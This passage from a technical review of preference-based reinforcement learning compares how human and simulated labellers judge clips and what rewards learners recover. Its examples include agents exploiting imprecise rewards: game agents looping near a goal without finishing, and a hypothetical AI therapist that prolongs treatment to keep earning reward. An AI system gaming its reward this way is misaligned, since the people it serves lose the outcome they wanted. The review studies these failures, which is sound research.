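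Choi and colleagues credit this finding to Shin, Dragan and Brown (2022) and to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They say that typical offline algorithms can learn good policies from D4RL even if every reward is zero, random or the negative of the true one.

The results of Kim and colleagues contain a likely example. On a walking dataset that includes expert recordings, agents trained with every combination of reward model and labels scored between 108 and 111, and the agent trained on the true reward scored 108. The agents may hardly have needed labels of either kind, so this agreement doesn't show that scripted labels are as good as human ones. The maze results are more informative, because scores on a single dataset ranged from 4 to 68 depending on the reward model and the labels.

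The problem extends beyond D4RL. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested offline algorithms with wrong rewards on 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the collection that also supplied B-Pref's arm tasks. Two of the algorithms generally succeeded about as often as an agent that copied the recorded actions, or more often. A third algorithm's performance declined gently as the reward moved further from the true one, but in many cases it was still not much worse than that of the copying agent.

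Choi and colleagues therefore made new recordings in which the reward matters. An agent trained with the true reward closed a box 93% of the time, but one trained with a standard reward model and 500 scripted labels did so only 10% of the time. For opening a drawer, the success rates were 100% and 98%, so even this collection includes tasks that are poor tests of a learned reward's quality.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted these recordings because agents can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. It also kept the scripted teacher, including the tie threshold of 12.5, so the labels still come from comparing summed rewards, as the standard learner assumes.

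### Other ways to simulate a labeller

A simulated labeller could take the future into account if it could estimate what each action leads to. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) used a critic, a network trained to make such estimates, to label clips from six robot-arm tasks. Training a critic takes more work than adding up rewards, and the critic inherits any flaws in the reward function. On a door-opening task, the paper's method earned the highest return of the methods compared but had a relatively low success rate. The paper's explanation is that agents can exploit an imprecise reward. In such a task, the "true" reward is a poor target for any simulated labeller.

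*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares whole trajectories because partial-return labels for clips don't match human judgements. The researchers would have preferred to label clips by regret, but judged it too difficult and computationally demanding to calculate in their three realistic tasks, which all have continuous states. Two also have continuous actions.

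By their account, the trajectories in a pair share their first and last states, so the values of those states cancel when the two are compared. A program still labels the pairs by adding up rewards, but the labels no longer depend on the assumption that people ignore what lies outside a clip.

One of the authors, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, also worked on the delivery-game study, so this change of practice isn't independent support for its findings. The change also makes it harder for the learner to work out which steps mattered, because one label covers a whole episode, and an episode of the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps. The authors suspect that this difficulty explains some of the noise in their results.

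## What is learned when people judge beyond the clip

In the delivery game, people gave the value of a clip's last state almost as much weight as the rewards inside the clip. The partial-return model has no term for that value, so a learner that uses it can fit such choices only by changing the rewards it learns. In the corridor, where the true reward for every step is −1, it would learn a higher reward for steps towards the goal than for steps away from it. The learned reward would then include some of what people expect to happen later.

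This can be harmless, since an agent rewarded for making progress will usually finish the task. But an agent rewarded for being close to success may collect more reward by staying close and never finishing.

### Labels that follow regret

In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues studied what happens if people choose by regret but the learner assumes partial return. The partial-return model adds up the reward at each step, while the regret model adds up the action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action. The learner therefore learns approximately the advantages and treats them as rewards.

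In the corridor, the advantages are the rewards shaped by the state value, which are 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step back. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every task. If the highest reward in each state is 0, no policy can earn more than 0 in total, and an agent that always takes a best action earns exactly 0. This holds for any discount factor.

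Shaping rewards by the state value makes learning easy, and the fitted rewards also had this benefit. Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to 100,000 noiseless comparisons in each of 100 simulated tasks, then trained agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents learned faster from the fitted rewards than from the true ones (p < 0.00003).

Knox and colleagues think it is even better to skip reinforcement learning and have the agent take the action with the highest score. *PAWS* (2026) also treats the learned function as an advantage. It fits the function to comparisons of clips, then updates the policy using each clip's total advantage.

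Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to chatbots. The usual training method scores each answer without considering later turns of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an answer can affect later turns. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for those effects, and choosing the answer with the highest score is correct. This works only if labellers consider how an answer will affect the rest of the conversation.

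### The best action has to score zero

The proof requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, but comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every score. In the corridor, scores of 1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back fit the labels as well as 0 and −2 do. With the first pair, a step forward and a step back add up to 1, so an agent that maximizes the summed score will pace the corridor forever. An agent that takes the higher-scoring action in each state will still walk to the goal.

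Knox and colleagues trace the problem in deterministic, undiscounted tasks to loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If any loop has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it without limit and will never finish. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent will end the episode, even when it should continue.

In 1,005 of 1,080 learning runs on 90 small grid tasks, an agent that used the learned scores as rewards and one that took the highest-scoring action performed equally well. In 73 of the other 75 runs, the highest total score of any loop correctly predicted which agent would do better.

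One remedy is to shift the scores in each state so that the best action scores 0. After this change, the two kinds of agent performed identically on the 90 tasks. Knox and colleagues don't recommend it, though, because it could change the optimal policies if people do choose by partial return.

Knox and colleagues prefer to include clips that continue past the end of an episode with a reward of 0, which also fixed the partial-return learner in the delivery game. On 30 tasks, including these clips moved the best scores closer to 0 (p < 10<sup>−7</sup>) and made a large difference to agents that used the scores as rewards. The best scores still weren't exactly 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains.

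A program that followed the regret model generated all these labels, so the results show what happens if people choose by regret, but not whether they do.

The same team had earlier tried both possible mismatches on 100 simulated delivery maps. Learning worked best when the assumed preference model was the one that had generated the labels. Assuming partial return when the labels followed regret did less harm than assuming regret when they followed partial return. So partial return is the safer assumption for someone who doesn't know how people choose. The researchers weren't worried about the more harmful mismatch because people don't appear to choose by partial return, but it could matter for labellers who have learned to judge clips by their summed reward.

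### Means rewarded as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a much worse outcome. They imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook them more often, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

Their main example has three states: the start, the halfway point and the goal. At each step, the agent can stay or try to move on. Moving on from the start succeeds with a small probability ε, while moving on from the halfway point always leads to the goal. After the goal, the agent returns to the start. The reward for each step is 0 at the start, −1 at the halfway point and *M* at the goal. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

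Let *M* be 20 and ε be 1/15. An agent that always tries to move on averages 15 steps at the start for every one at the halfway point and one at the goal. Its average reward per step is (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.1. An agent that waits at the halfway point forever averages −1, the lowest possible average.

The halfway point has a high state value because the goal is one step away. Relative to the start, its value is 16.8 and the goal's is 18.9. Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward that mixes the true reward with these values:

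$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*$$

β is the degree of conflation, and is unrelated to the inverse temperature that other papers also call β. The table shows what an agent does with different mixtures. The learned reward at the start is set to 0 throughout, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward.

| β | Learned reward at halfway point | Learned reward at goal | Learned average if the agent moves on | Learned average if it waits halfway | True average of the agent's choice |
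|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 19.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.1 | 16.8 | −1 |

The agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, traps the agent if *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

They also show how fitting partial return can produce the extreme case of β = 1. Suppose people compare one-step clips that start in the same state, and choose by bootstrapped return, which is the summed reward plus the value of the last state. The reward for the shared first state cancels, so their choices depend only on the values of the last states. A learner that assumes partial return and assigns a reward to each state will learn the state values plus a constant. This result requires unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect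 all the states. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

### Why one result is benign and the other isn't

An advantage measures how much an action changes the agent's prospects, while a state value measures the prospects themselves. In the three-state example, waiting at the halfway point has an advantage of about −2.1, because each step of waiting gives a reward of −1 and forgoes the average reward of 1.1. An agent that uses advantages as rewards will therefore move on, whereas one that uses state values can collect 16.8 per step by waiting.

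If two clips start in the same state and nothing depends on chance, the value of that state cancels, so people who choose by regret give the same labels as people who choose by bootstrapped return. The reward learned from those labels depends on the reward model's inputs. A model that takes the action as input can give waiting at the halfway point a low score and moving on a high one, but a model that takes only the state has to give that point a single score, which will be high.

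When clips start in different states, the learned reward also depends on how much people allow for the value of the starting state. In the delivery game, people subtracted only about half of that value. If people judged one-step clips of the three-state task with the same weights, the learned reward would have a β of about 0.29, well above the level that traps the agent.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable:

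- Some states have high rewards, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high values and rewards well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

They suggest that the game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent had to use a ladder to get a key needed to complete the level. Completing the level would have ended the game, but the agent could reach the top rung any number of times, and it stayed there indefinitely. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a suspect's window without catching the suspect.

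These failures look like the three-state example, but human foresight may not have caused them. In the 2017 robot experiments, learned rewards also seemed to credit earlier steps when a script labelled the clips by their true sums. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state task, and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

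They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist that treats people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute at first, then for longer. A system that learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts might earn reward for every short success. Because cured patients leave, the system could earn more reward by repeating the first exercise than by completing the treatment.

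### Learning reward and value together

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proposes giving the learner somewhere else to put people's expectations. The learner fits two functions to the labels, a reward *r* and an end-state value *V*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\big[R_A + V(\text{end}_A)\big] - \big[R_B + V(\text{end}_B)\big]\Big)$$

The fitted *V* doesn't have to be accurate. It represents what the person believes will follow, and the agent trains on *r* alone.

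The paper's first example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot takes a single step to the left edge. In another, it takes two steps in a different direction. Each step has a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 and −2, and a person who adds up rewards prefers the first clip. A person who looks ahead might prefer either, depending on whether they believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

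For example, a row of seven squares might have the treasure on square 7 and the robot on square 2. The first clip ends on square 1 and the second on square 4.

| What the person believes | Clip to square 1 | Clip to square 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The row has a wall at each end | −1 − 6 = −7 | −2 − 3 = −5 |
| The row wraps around | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 3 = −5 |

Suppose the row has walls but the person thinks it wraps around, and so prefers the first clip. A regret-based learner with a correct model of the walls can fit this choice only by placing a large reward near the left edge, whereas a learner that fits both functions can give square 1 a high value and keep the reward at −1 per step.

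Marklund and Van Roy support the model with two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes which long-run futures the person prefers, including futures that depend on chance. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person may imagine any policy and any rules for the environment, as long as the starting point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

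These axioms imply that some pair of functions *r* and *V* reproduces all the person's choices between clips, and that in any such pair, *r* correctly describes the person's preferences between futures. Mistaken beliefs about the environment change *V* but can change *r* only by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of futures in a task that never ends.

### What it costs to separate them

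The paper tests the method on a 5 × 5 grid. The goal is the top right corner, which has a reward of 1, while all other squares have 0. Two simulated people share this goal, but one wrongly believes that the grid wraps around and therefore sees every corner as close to the goal. Each compares short random clips according to the bootstrapped-return model.

The learner recovered the same reward function from both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. At four seconds per answer, finding the 25 rewards and 25 values would take about 17 hours. The 2017 experiments used little more than a third as many human labels for each Atari game. The grid experiment was deliberately hard, because it excluded pairs of clips that ended on the same square. The learner also had to find each square's numbers separately, whereas a neural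 network could use what it learned about one square to estimate others.

Large end values obscure the rewards. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 or 8, learning slowed significantly. Comparing only clips with the same last state sped up learning, especially when the values were large, because the values then cancel. This option requires enough clips that happen to end in the same state.

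When clips are very short, it may be impossible to separate reward from value. In the corridor, suppose people judge by bootstrapped return, with a reward of −1 per step and a value of minus the distance to the goal. If every clip is one step long, their answers fit equally well with a value of 0 everywhere and a reward for each step of −1 minus the distance to the goal after that step. Under this second explanation, being near the goal is rewarding in itself.

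Two-step clips can distinguish these explanations because they show how people treat a state in the middle of a clip compared with the same state at the end. One clip might go from distance 5 to 4 and back, and another from 5 to 6 and back. Under the first explanation, both score −7 and people choose each half the time. Under the second, the scores are −11 and −13, and 88% of people choose the clip that passes closer to the goal.

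The bootstrapped-return model also leaves out the starting position, which people partly took into account in the delivery game. Marklund and Van Roy mention that the score could include a third function, for the value of the first state. The learner could then no longer distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, because the two value functions could offset the difference. In an undiscounted task, that ambiguity wouldn't change the best policy.

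### Which assumption survives which labels

Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when the learner has the wrong preference model. The table shows whether unlimited labels of the right kind lead to a reward that matches the person's goals. The regret rows assume that the agent knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
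|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped-return assumption does at least as well as the others in every row. If people choose by partial return, the learner can set all end values to 0. If they choose by regret with correct beliefs, the learner can again set the end values to 0 and learn the advantages as rewards.

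A learner that assumes regret fails with partial-return labels because it treats immediate rewards as a measure of how good decisions are. In the paper's example, staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward, while leaving gives a reward of 0 but leads to a bad state where every step gives -1. People who add up rewards prefer a one-step clip of leaving to a one-step clip of staying. The learner treats this preference as evidence that leaving is the better decision, so the agent leaves.

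A learner that assumes partial return fails with bootstrapped labels because its errors depend on which clips it was trained on. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. Adding reward and state value gives 1 for the first clip and −0.5 for the second, so people prefer the first. If the dataset contains enough pairs like this, the learner will give the first action the higher reward.

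None of the three learners in the table can correct for labels based on regret and mistaken beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around will see leaving by the left edge as a good decision, and all three learners will teach the robot to walk into the wall. The table also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show whether bootstrapped return is worth using when labels are scarce, given the extra numbers it requires.

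### Whose future people imagine

Regret compares a clip with perfect play, but a person watching a clumsy robot may not expect perfect play to follow. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the best policy in the regret model with the policy that the person believes the agent will have after training. In their driving study, people who had watched a crash favoured more cautious clips, which suggests that such beliefs affect labels.

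In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a labeller who assumes perfect driving will prefer it. A car that learns from this label but steers imprecisely may go over the edge. A labeller who expects poor steering will prefer the inland road, which wastes time if the car turns out to drive well.

Labellers should therefore judge by what the agent will be able to do. Dandekar and colleagues define a labeller's ideal belief as one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the given clips. They prove that if a labeller's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times the labeller's error. The proof assumes noiseless labels of one-step clips and a learner that follows every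 label.

A test of this idea used a 7 × 7 grid with two cliffs and a goal. The agent sometimes acted at random, and a simulated labeller's assumption about how often it did so could be right or wrong. The table gives the agent's average return after training.

| Randomness the labeller assumed | Agent acts at random 0% of the time | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
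| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but at 10% randomness a labeller who assumed perfect play did better. The correct belief helped only a little at 30%, so support for the theory is mixed.

Dandekar and colleagues advise showing labellers how the current agent behaves, or telling them about its known limits. They add that the examples should be representative, because hiding the agent's failures would manipulate the labels.

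A learner that assumes partial return would make these beliefs part of the reward. If labellers avoid the cliff road because they expect the car to swerve, the learned reward will penalise driving near the edge, even after the car has learned to steer well.

*SP3O* assumes instead that people imagine the agent continuing to act as it does in the clip. They add their estimate of the future reward to the clip's discounted reward, and that estimate may be wrong by up to ν.

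The method also avoids learning a reward function. It asks about each pair of clips many times, estimates the difference between their scores from the share of answers favouring each, and adjusts the policy directly. In principle, this should help with the halfway trap. If the agent starts to wait at the halfway point, a judge who expects it to keep waiting will see little value in being there. This works only if the judge keeps labelling throughout training.

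The paper also analyses how long the clips should be. If people watch *N* steps in total, in clips of *L* steps, the error in estimating a policy's worth is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

where δ is now the chance that the bound fails. The first term grows with clip length, because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. The second term shrinks, because discounting reduces the effect of people's mistakes about what comes next. It shrinks slowly, though. With γ = 0.99, 96% of the mistake remains with 5-step clips and 61% with 50-step clips.

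In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length rose as the number of steps available for labelling increased, which fits this analysis. On three robot tasks with episodes of different lengths, SP3O did better on the longest episodes than three methods that compare whole trajectories. The comparison favoured SP3O, because it counted as the winner if any of its three clip lengths came first.

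The robot tests used a simulated judge instead of people. It used the rewards the agent later earned in the same run, so it had far better foresight than a person would. It also answered each question 50 times. With 20-step clips and 1,000-step episodes, a full training run would take more than 11 million answers. The paper acknowledges the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggests that another AI system could provide it.

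In a further test, SP3O trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing single sentences instead of whole passages. It did better than one rival method and about as well as another. As the passages got longer, SP3O needed fewer training steps to reduce toxicity, while both rivals slowed down. A program labelled each sentence only by its own toxicity, so the gain came from comparing shorter pieces of text, not from looking ahead.
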